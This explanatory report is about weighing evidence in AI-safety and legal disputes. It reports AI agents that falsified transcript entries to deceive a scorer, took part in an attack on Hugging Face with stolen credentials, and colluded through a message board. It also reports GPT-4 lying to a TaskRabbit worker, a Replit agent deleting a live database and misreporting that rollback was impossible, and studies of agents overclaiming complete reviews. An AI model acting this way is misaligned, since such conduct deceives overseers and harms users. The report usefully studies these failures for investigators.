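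More seriously, at least 96 of the transcripts, just over 7%, contained falsified entries, in which the recorded result was not what the recorded command had produced. The agents falsified the entries deliberately, while looking for a way to deceive the scorer they wrongly expected to check for cheating. The investigators found no sign that the agents aimed to mislead people.

The true number is probably higher than 96, because the search that produced that count missed a case the investigators already knew about, in the transcript of the agent that had founded the board. An earlier search for deception had found none of the falsification. But the 7% is a share of transcripts, and most transcripts were extremely long, so the share of entries that were falsified must be far smaller. Every falsified entry the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

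A subtler falsification might have left no trace. Wijk and colleagues reply that the gap between crude tests and well-hidden tampering is wide, so they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate quality. The argument is sensible, but it depends on the agents having improved gradually and within the available transcripts.

The 7% weakens the main finding less than it seems to. Hugging Face recovered its own log of the attack from a machine outside OpenAI, so the evidence for the break-in does not depend on these transcripts. The figure of about 700 participants and the findings about motive do depend on them.

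The agents also tried to rewrite entries after the fact by editing log files they could reach inside their containers. OpenAI recorded the transcripts by another route, so the edits did not affect them. In his short post about the investigation, Greenblatt reports that the team saw no successful change to the source of the transcripts between 7 and 13 July. Keeping the record out of the agents' reach evidently helped. A hash chain, which makes later changes to a log detectable, would not have helped with the falsified results, because they were already false when they were recorded.

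OpenAI's staff could have changed the records too. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. But OpenAI also supplied the exact times the investigators used to test their estimates, the date of the copy and the description of the searches. An error in any of these would be hard to detect from the data alone.

### Crash data that Tesla said it did not have

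When a company reports that a record is missing, it may have deleted the record, lost track of it or looked in the wrong place. All three possibilities came up in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash wanted the "collision snapshot", a file showing what the car's cameras had detected before the impact. Tesla said it didn't have the file. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers right after the crash, received an automatic confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. A software engineer on the Autopilot team later testified that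 someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the company's central database.

About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician also attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it. Switching on such a computer can start software updates, which might overwrite a file already marked for deletion.

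The police still had both computers in 2024. Tesla proposed powering up the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected strongly, and in October he examined a forensic copy of its contents instead. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony that someone had probably deleted it.

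In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and responsible for $243 million in damages. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company reimburse the plaintiffs for what they had spent recovering it. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and argued that the snapshot helped Tesla's case because it showed the driver had time to react.

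News reports differ on who found the file. A CBS News report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Tesla Had Fatal Crash Recording*, credits "a forensic data expert". That may be because a forensic engineer named Alan Moore testified and the hacker did not. The confirmation message was as useful as the snapshot because, without it, Tesla could have argued that the upload had failed and that it had never had the file.

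### Edited conversations

Most readers see only transcripts that somebody has prepared for publication, and that preparation can matter more than any gap in the original.

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient, and he circulated an "interview" with it as evidence. In a note at the start of the published version, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), he says that he and a colleague combined several chat sessions into one. He also says that they edited some of their own prompts and marked the ones they changed, but did not edit LaMDA's replies.

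The confidential version inside Google disclosed more. Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* reported that this version was an "amalgamation" of nine interviews, edited for readability and "narrative coherence". Mind Matters' *When LaMDA “Talked” to a Google Engineer, Turns Out It Had Help* (2022) adds that the interviews took place over two days and that the editors reordered some exchanges because the originals went off topic. The opening note to the published version doesn't mention the reordering. The introduction to the internal version calls the transcript "a March 2022 interview", as if there had been only one.

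Editing the prompts and combining conversations make the transcript less reliable even if the replies are unaltered, because a language model's reply depends heavily on what came before it. Early in the interview, Lemoine says he assumes that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks if that is true. LaMDA answers "Absolutely" and adds that it is a person. The printed question is leading and marked "edited", so the reader doesn't know what LaMDA was agreeing to. Later he asks how its inner experience has changed during "this conversation", but the reader can't tell which of the nine conversations he meant or what LaMDA had just been discussing.

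Lemoine disclosed much of the editing, and there is no need to suspect him of inventing anything. A complete transcript would have shown how often LaMDA gave dull or contradictory answers to the same questions and how much prompting the striking answers took, though it would not have settled whether the model was sentient.

A shortened transcript from the following year spread even more widely. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described the model's risks, included a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that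 it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

The system card's summary leaves out human help that the evaluators describe in their own fuller account. GPT-4 could not use a web browser by itself, so a researcher carried out its actions. The researcher also suggested trying TaskRabbit. Both accounts include the lie, so the example is still good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone to complete a task. It is much weaker evidence for the popular version of the story, in which GPT-4 thought of hiring a human and did so without help.

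## Accounts and analyses written by AI systems

Lemoine and the GPT-4 evaluators shortened or edited records of what a model had done. Increasingly, AI systems write the accounts themselves, in two roles that are prone to different errors. Sometimes an agent is something like a witness, because a user asks it to explain its own conduct. Investigators also use models more like junior researchers, to work out what happened from records too long for people to read.

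### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to make no changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running commands without permission and said it had panicked when its queries came back empty.

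The agent also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not help. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), which follows his posts day by day, reports that he wrote on 19 July that the rollback had worked after all. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, a rollback includes database changes, so checking the documentation would have cast doubt on the agent's claim.

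Some of the agent's statements were more reliable than others. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, but the agent's claim about the rollback was false. Its claim about panic is harder to assess, because no log entry could show that a program panicked. A log could, however, show whether queries had returned nothing just before the deletion, which would be a clue to the cause.

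A language model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer from the text it has. That text may include the commands it ran, but not the computation that led to them. So the model can describe its actions correctly and still invent the reason for them. The agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure" was no evidence that the rest of its account was right, even if the apology sounded candid. Lemkin already had reason to doubt the account, because he had complained that the agent created fake data and reports. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged it.

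The public evidence consists mostly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and The Register wrote only that the screenshots "appear to be" Replit's messages. Accounts of the recovery also differ, since Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Lemkin credits the rollback in his own post.

### How often agents misreport their own work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. All the files in a task fitted into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room.

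A program listed the files the agent had seen, counting a file if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final report with that list. The researchers also planted one to four defects in each task to see whether the agents would report them.

| Files touched, and what the agent reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
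|---|---|---|
| All files | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Some files, and the report admitted the gap | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Some files, and the report did not mention the gap | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Some files, but the report claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models did no better. The agents that disclosed they had not read every file missed the most defects. Their reports were more useful only because a reader would have known to check the rest.

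These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, and used large collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But their test was lenient, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had read less than half of the lines.

Training may explain some of this, though the experiment did not test the cause. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the experiment came out after that change, and 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

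A shorter log or a better memory might not help much. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested four fairly small open-weight models. It measured how often an agent took an unauthorised action after reading the fact that should have stopped it, and how often it then gave a false report.

| Model | Unauthorised action after reading the fact | False reports after such an action |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 13% | 5% |
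| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% |

The two models that broke the rules least often were the most likely to give false reports when they did break them, although they did so rarely enough that there are relatively few reports to judge. Giving the agent the true activity log before it wrote its report reduced what the paper calls "laundering lies" only from 80% to 71%. The paper concludes that the agents misreport knowingly, which may go too far, since a model can fail to use a fact in its context. But the result does show that giving an agent its own log is not enough to make its account reliable.

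The same paper found that the most advanced agents tended to write a false justification *before* the violation. This is a problem for anyone who prefers records made at the time, because the transcript then includes a false statement that somebody had authorised the action. Only the instructions the agent received can show whether the action was authorised. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an evaluator needs the agent's full instructions as well as its actions to identify cheating.

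An agent's chain of thought is usually better evidence than an explanation the agent gives later when asked, because the agent wrote it before the outcome. It can show that a model considered giving wrong answers on purpose and then answered honestly, which the answers alone would not show. But it can also leave out whatever drove the decision.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions, and Smyth and colleagues quote its finding that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment (not of all sessions). Its data came from developers who had agreed to public logging, and it could count only failures that showed up in their corrections. A false report that fooled the developer would not appear, so the study probably undercounts false reports.

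### GPT-5.6 Sol as an investigator

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face incident, many of them several million tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word, and a person would take around 50 hours to read a million tokens of prose. Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens, reading them all once would have taken one person more than 30 working years, and the three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises.

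The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, often through one agent that divided the work among layers of subagents. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid access to the model), which OpenAI provided free. By their last visit, they could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to follow, and the investigators could not fully check it either.

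Some of the errors were simple. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the investigators did not notice the omission for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, and they expect there are more errors they haven't found.

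The summaries also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had described the change as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the attacking agent had approval from the message board. That approval came from other agents, which had no authority to give it.

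GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident it analyzed. About 5% of the agents involved were copies of Sol, and almost all the rest were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. The investigators saw no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about agents colluding might make Sol more likely to collude.

The lenient summaries seem more likely to result from shared habits of judgement than from deliberate protection. If a model finds an excuse convincing while attacking a company, another copy may find it convincing while reading the transcript. This would be a problem even if no analysis agent meant to deceive anyone. It is unclear from the report whether the investigators could have used another company's model.

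The report's count of about 700 attackers depends more on Sol than some of its other findings do, because Sol classified every transcript. The count covers activities that clearly served the attack, such as looking online for exposed Hugging Face credentials, as well as the break-in itself. It is therefore more accurate to say that the 700 took part in the attack than that they broke into Hugging Face.

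The finding that agents seldom tried to avoid detection by humans is weaker than the finding that transcript entries were falsified. It rests largely on Sol's searches turning up few clear examples, and a lenient reader could find few even if there were many. An earlier search for deception had also missed the falsified entries. Once Sol had pointed out a falsified entry, people could inspect it themselves, so that finding requires less trust in Sol.

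### How accurately models read long records

In the investigation, a search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten examples, of which the investigators judged only three to six to be real. In the message tracing on the second visit, OpenAI's more detailed search found the writers of twice as many messages as the analysis agent had, so the agent had missed at least half of what it could have found. These numbers are too small to give a general error rate, but they show both false positives and missed cases.

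Smyth and colleagues ran a larger experiment on a similar task. The agent reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when it had received every line needed to identify the defect, and 1.8% of the time when it had not.

GPT-5.6 Sol touched every file in 41 of its 100 runs. In the other 59, it reported a complete review 34 times, didn't mention the gap 22 times and disclosed it only three times. In a further experiment with six models, including Sol, agents covered more files when they were required to use subagents. But when a review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of reports didn't disclose this, depending on the model. An investigator who assigns transcripts to layers of subagents therefore can't rely on the final summary to mention transcripts that no agent opened.

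Accuracy also depends on what the model is looking for. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that models show promise at finding explicit rather than subtle signs of cheating. In a broader assessment, METR (2026) found that agents did well on software projects where progress is easy to verify, and much worse where they needed strategic judgement or had to model an adversary. Finding the action that posted a message is closer to the easily verified work, and explaining why an agent attacked is closer to the strategic and adversarial work.

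None of these figures measures how well a model builds an incident timeline, which also requires putting events in the right order and noticing which ones are missing.

### Working rules

Investigators should decide in advance whether a missed event or a false alarm would do more harm. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for coding agents that deleted a database. Such events are rare, so a person can check every hit, and the search should be broad enough to miss as few as possible. To estimate how common a behaviour was, however, investigators need both kinds of error to be low.

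An agent's explanation of its own conduct is a lead to follow up. In the Replit case, that would have meant trying the rollback and looking for the empty queries in the log. Such checks catch false statements that a record or test can contradict, but they don't catch what the agent left out. Investigators who follow only the agent's leads let it determine what they examine.

When a model summarises other records, every important claim should point to a specific log entry that a person can open. This would have exposed the invented differences between the two sets of transcripts, but it would not have corrected the summary of the malicious change, where every fact could be accurate and the overall impression still wrong. Reading the surrounding entries helps with that problem, and Dubois and colleagues suggest, for example, reading five turns before and after the moment of interest. Tracing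 a claim to the log also doesn't help if an agent falsified the entry.

The model doing the analysis also leaves a log. Investigators can use a program to list which transcripts the model opened, as Smyth and colleagues did with files, and check its summary against that list. This catches false claims of a complete review, but it can't establish whether the model understood the transcripts it opened.

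People should also read a random sample of the model's results. If they check 50 of its claims and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 6%. This check can't find events the model missed, so they also need a second sample from the records in which the model found nothing. Dubois and colleagues describe a search for refusals that used phrases such as "not able" and "sorry". Reading transcripts by hand showed that the search had missed refusals worded differently.

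Random samples often miss rare events. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain something important, a sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including one. Even when the sample does include one, the important part is harder to find in a long transcript. A random sample of 30 from the Hugging Face set would have had about a 90% chance of including a transcript with falsified entries, but the reader would still have had to find a few short tests among perhaps millions of tokens.

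Repeating the analysis with a second model can catch errors particular to the first. The second model should preferably come from another developer, have played no part in the incident, and not see the first model's conclusions. If each model misses 20% of events and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. If they miss the same events, the figure stays at 20%. The real figure is probably in between, since different developers' models share some weaknesses. All twelve models in the file-review experiment, for example, misled readers about most of their incomplete reviews. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Where they disagree, a person should read the original entries.

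## Grading emails, memos and minutes about a safety decision

Logs show what a computer system did, but disputes over safety decisions are more often about what people told one another, which is recorded in emails, chat messages, memos and minutes. People write these for particular readers and often want something from those readers, so two genuine documents by the same person can give opposite impressions.

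### Questions to ask about a document

A reader should ask who wrote the document, when, for whom and why. The reader should also check whether the writer saw the events or only heard about them, and what surrounds any quoted passage. The document should then be graded separately for each claim, because it can be strong evidence of what its author believed but poor evidence that the belief was true.

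The intended reader of a document affects how far to trust it. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints about Altman's management that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, dated 30 September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman himself. She wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. She had good reason to be accurate, because she was describing her own working life to someone who had been there and could contradict her. The date shows that she didn't invent these criticisms to justify his dismissal a year later. But they were about management, so they are little help in a dispute over safety reviews.

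The other set is 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours during his brief removal in November 2023. Murati told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, but anyone who read only the text would assume Murati was hearing the board's reasons for the first time. The text may be literally true, but Murati had reason to leave out her own role, since Altman might soon be her boss again.

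In the same exchange, Altman asked whether things looked "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". She was telling him how matters stood with the board, not giving her opinion of the dismissal, but her message is easy to misread without his question.

Highlighting passages in a complete document can also influence how someone reads it. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy complained that Musk's lawyers had shown Sutskever highlighted exhibits while giving her side clean copies. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo agreed that none of the highlighting was in the originals.

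### Why courts prefer routine records

American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true, mainly because the person who made it can't be cross-examined about it in court. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time. The business must also have kept the record as part of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A judge can still exclude a record if the other side shows that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

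Courts accept routine business records as evidence because a business relies on them and suffers if they are wrong. A clerk who fills in the same form every day also has little reason to slant one entry. These reasons don't apply to a document written with a dispute in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement that its engineer had given two days after a crash at a level crossing. The engineer had died before the trial. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a business record, because its main use was "in litigating, not in railroading".

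The best routine record in a dispute about safety reviews would be the DSB's own list of decisions, provided someone made an entry for every model, disputed or not. Sutskever's memo is more like the engineer's statement. He compiled it for directors who were already discussing Altman with him, and he testified that he thought the appropriate action was "Termination".

Board minutes are harder to grade. Companies keep them routinely, but the people who draft them know that a court may read them, so minutes tend to record decisions and leave out who said what. A line such as "management reported on safety reviews" would show that the subject came up at a meeting, but not what Altman told the directors.

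Casual messages, such as complaints on Slack, often fail the business-records test too, because companies rarely produce them as a regular practice. They can still reach a jury by other routes. A court can usually admit a party's own statements against that party, and it can also admit a document for a limited purpose. For example, a judge could admit Sutskever's memo to show what the directors had read before they dismissed Altman, even if every accusation in it were false. Readers outside a courtroom don't need to exclude anything, but they can also separate what a document shows about what people had read from whether its claims are true.

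### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a safety review?

Altman is accused of falsely telling Murati in 2023, before the release of GPT-4 Turbo, that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need to go through the DSB. Reporters who have since read Sutskever's memos quote a Slack message in which Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, answered Murati's question about this. They also quote a comment from an OpenAI representative.

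| Evidence | Audience and setting | Basis | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon's Slack message, 2023 | Murati, in the course of work | His own advice | He was "confused where sam got that impression" |
| Sutskever's memo, autumn 2023 | Three directors he hoped would act | What Murati told and showed him | Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion |
| Sutskever's deposition, October 2025 | Lawyers, under oath | The same information from Murati | He did not know whether the model went through the DSB |
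| Murati's testimony, shown in May 2026 | Lawyers and jurors, under oath | Her own conversations with both men | Altman's statement was untrue, and she made sure the model went through the DSB |
| Altman's testimony, May 2026 | Jurors, under oath | His own conduct | He was "not trying to deceive the board" |
| OpenAI's comment, 2026 | Reporters | Not stated | The matter was "not a big deal" |

The memo has a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said that every screenshot in that section had come from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He also had not checked several other stories in the memo with the people they concerned. He said it "didn't occur to me" because he had fully believed what Murati told him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not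 know whether they had.

Another part of the memo is partly firsthand. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of lying during a dispute involving another researcher, Jakub Pachocki. Sutskever testified that Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. He knew firsthand what Altman had told him, but he would have needed Pachocki to tell him what Pachocki had heard. Each story in the memo therefore needs its own grade, and the GPT-4 Turbo story gets one of the lower ones.

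By the time of his deposition, Sutskever had become less confident in his old evidence, but he hadn't found any new evidence against it. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His retreat also suited OpenAI, and *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a report of his trial testimony, describes him as one of the company's largest known individual shareholders. He may have been entirely sincere, but the deposition isn't a neutral correction of a biased memo.

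Murati is a much better witness on this point, because she heard Altman's statement and then asked Kwon about it herself. Jurors watched her recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No". She also described the matter more mildly, as "misalignment" between the two men, and said that what they were telling her was "not the same thing". Peters sums this up as testimony that Altman lied to her. Her "No" can mean that, but it can also mean only that what he said was wrong, whether or not he knew it.

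Murati now runs a competitor of OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about her testimony. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his removal, so her testimony was not simply hostile.

### How many sources are there?

Several articles repeat Murati's "No", but they aren't independent confirmations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, links to Peters's report in The Verge for the exchange, and *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* also relies on The Verge.

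Peters doesn't name the model, but the second of those articles says it was GPT-4 Turbo and credits the New Yorker with identifying it. The deposition supports this, because Eddy called the episode "the Turbo matter" while going through the memo's section on Kwon and the DSB.

Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, appears to corroborate the accusation, but her account may not be independent of Sutskever's. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she testified that Altman had wrongly cited the legal department when he said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review. She also testified that Sutskever had sent her an email describing "dozens of pages of examples" of Altman's behaviour. If she learned about GPT-4 Turbo from the memo, both accounts go back to Murati. Kwon's Slack message is more valuable evidence because someone other than Murati wrote it, although she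 probably passed it on.

According to the same article, the conversation took place before the model's "launch in India". Other accounts of a missed review in India concern Microsoft's test of an earlier model in 2022, but GPT-4 Turbo did not come out until November 2023. McCauley may have confused the two episodes, or the reporter may have done so while condensing her testimony, and a reader would need her exact words to tell which.

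### What the evidence supports

Altman's reported replies are too general to settle much. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him denying that he tried to deceive the board and saying there had been "misunderstandings". It also reports that he said he was not aware of some specific accusations. Neither Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) nor Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports an answer about the DSB. His denial about the board doesn't cover what he told Murati, who was not a director.

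On this evidence, Altman very probably told Murati that the legal department had cleared the model to skip the review, and Kwon did not recognise that as his advice. Murati gave a consistent account under oath, Kwon's message fits it, and the reported replies don't contradict it.

It is also fairly likely that the model went through the DSB, because Murati said she made sure it did. In a question to an expert witness, Molo assumed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. That assumption conflicts with the testimony of Murati, the best witness on Molo's side. Daily Journal reported that, during Altman's cross-examination, the judge reminded the jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence".

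The evidence does not establish that Altman knew his statement was false. Kwon could have written "confused where sam got that impression" because he had said something vague that Altman took as permission, or because he was politely describing a lie. A note or message from a conversation between the two men would be the best evidence on this point.

It is also unclear whether the rules required a review of GPT-4 Turbo. Kwon's message suggests only that he had not exempted the model. Murati sent it to the DSB "to be safe", in Peters's paraphrase, which suggests she may not have been sure a review was required. The DSB's rules at the time would settle this, and its approval record would show whether it finished the review before the release.

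### The GPT-4 features, and the test in India

The earlier accusation is that Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved more GPT-4 enhancements than it had. In Hagey's version, condensed in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the DSB had approved one of three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. The reporters who read Sutskever's memos date the meeting to December 2022 and add that Toner asked for documentation and found no approval for two of the features. One let users fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

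The two versions are consistent, since one approval out of three leaves two features unapproved. The longer version matters mainly because in it Toner checks documents rather than hearing a rumour. But both versions may come from Toner, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Even if the accusation is true in every detail, it shows only that Altman gave the directors a wrong report in December. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023, so the DSB could still have approved the other two features before the release. Altman's exact words matter because a director could misremember "these are going through the safety board", which might have been true, as "the safety board has approved these", which would have been false. The documentation Toner received would show what the DSB had approved by then, but only notes or a recording of the meeting could show what Altman said.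 He testified that he was not trying to deceive the board, which bears directly on this episode but leaves open whether he got the facts wrong.

Accounts of Microsoft's test in India name different products but probably describe the same event. In one published account, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT there. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. Campbell said that the model itself posed no great risk but that she was concerned about setting a precedent. She also conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. Her willingness to concede points to both sides makes her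 easier to believe, though a reader would still want to know whether she had worked on the review or heard about it from colleagues.

### Extracts from Brockman's journal

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept a private journal during the company's early years. Musk's lawyers obtained it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents the other requests. The journal does well on most of the questions above because Brockman wrote it at the time, from his own knowledge, and apparently only for himself.

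People use journals to try out thoughts they may later reject, so a journal is very good evidence of what was on its author's mind but weaker evidence of what the author decided or what colleagues had agreed. In one entry, Brockman wrote that he was happy not to become rich from OpenAI as long as nobody else did. In another, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Both entries could have been sincere when he wrote them.

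In January 2026 Musk quoted parts of the journal in a court filing. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that he had "cherry-picked" snippets whose meaning changed in context. It printed some of the material in the filing beside longer passages. One comparison concerns Musk's own remarks from 2017. According to OpenAI, the filing presented him as wanting the organisation to remain "essentially philanthropic", while in the longer passage he talked about moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp" or "C-corp", both forms of for-profit company.

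One of the most damaging journal entries also reads differently in context. Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal" the nonprofit, which on its own sounds like an admission about turning a charity into a business. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, connected the entry to discussions among Brockman, Altman and Sutskever about removing Musk from the board. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever decided against removing him, partly because it felt wrong personally. The entry could therefore be an argument for treating Musk fairly.

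Other entries are harder to explain away. Brockman wrote that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit company, only without him. Shortly before that, Brockman wrote that he couldn't see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit without a "very nasty fight", so he may have been describing how the conversion would look if they went ahead with it. But he evidently thought the accusation of dishonesty would be fair.

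OpenAI had as much interest as Musk in choosing what to print, so a longer extract could still be selective. A reader needs the whole entry and preferably the entries before and after it. In American courts, a party can ask the judge to put the rest of a document before the jury if fairness requires it, but no such rule applies to blog posts or press releases.

Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer also showed Musk documents that contradicted his testimony.

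### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors in *Musk v. Altman* found that Musk had missed the legal deadline to sue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They deliberated for less than two hours after a three-week trial with hundreds of pieces of evidence. Musk said he would appeal.

The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they didn't have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose, or whether they believed Altman. They had even less reason to decide whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors about the DSB, since Musk's lawyers raised that mainly to attack his honesty. The headline of Tabios (2026), *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, is accurate, but a reader could take it to mean that the jurors had believed Altman.

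The ground for the verdict also does not suggest that the accusations were true. Daily Journal's *Judge allows Elon Musk's fraud suit against OpenAI to proceed* (2026) reported that in January the judge refused OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial. That ruling meant only that there was a dispute for a jury to hear.

The lawsuit contributed to the safety dispute mainly by making documents and sworn answers public. These would be just as informative if Musk had won.

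### How records survive or disappear

Sutskever sent his memo to the directors as a disappearing email because he feared that it would leak. He testified that he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". Less than two years later, the memo was Exhibit 19 at his deposition. The sender's draft and any copies already made can survive after the recipient loses easy access to a disappearing message.

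Some of the images in the memos were photographs taken with a phone, apparently to keep company devices from recording the copying. A photograph of a screen preserves the words but not data such as the exact time of a message or whether the sender later edited it. Investigators who need those details have to get the original message from Slack's records, if the company still has them.

In the United States, people must take reasonable steps to keep relevant records once they expect a lawsuit. A judge can penalise a party that loses electronic records after that point. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost messages were unfavourable, require a finding that the party meant to keep the evidence from its opponent. Before anyone expects a lawsuit, a company can generally delete messages on its normal schedule. Readers who find that a message from 2022 is missing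 can therefore check how long the company kept such messages before treating the gap as suspicious.

A document can also survive even if neither the public nor the opposing side has seen it. Sutskever wrote a second memo criticising Brockman. When Molo asked who had a copy, Sutskever said his lawyers did. One of them, Simona Agnolucci, then told him not to answer questions about other copies based on what he had learned from his lawyers, saying this would reveal privileged communications.

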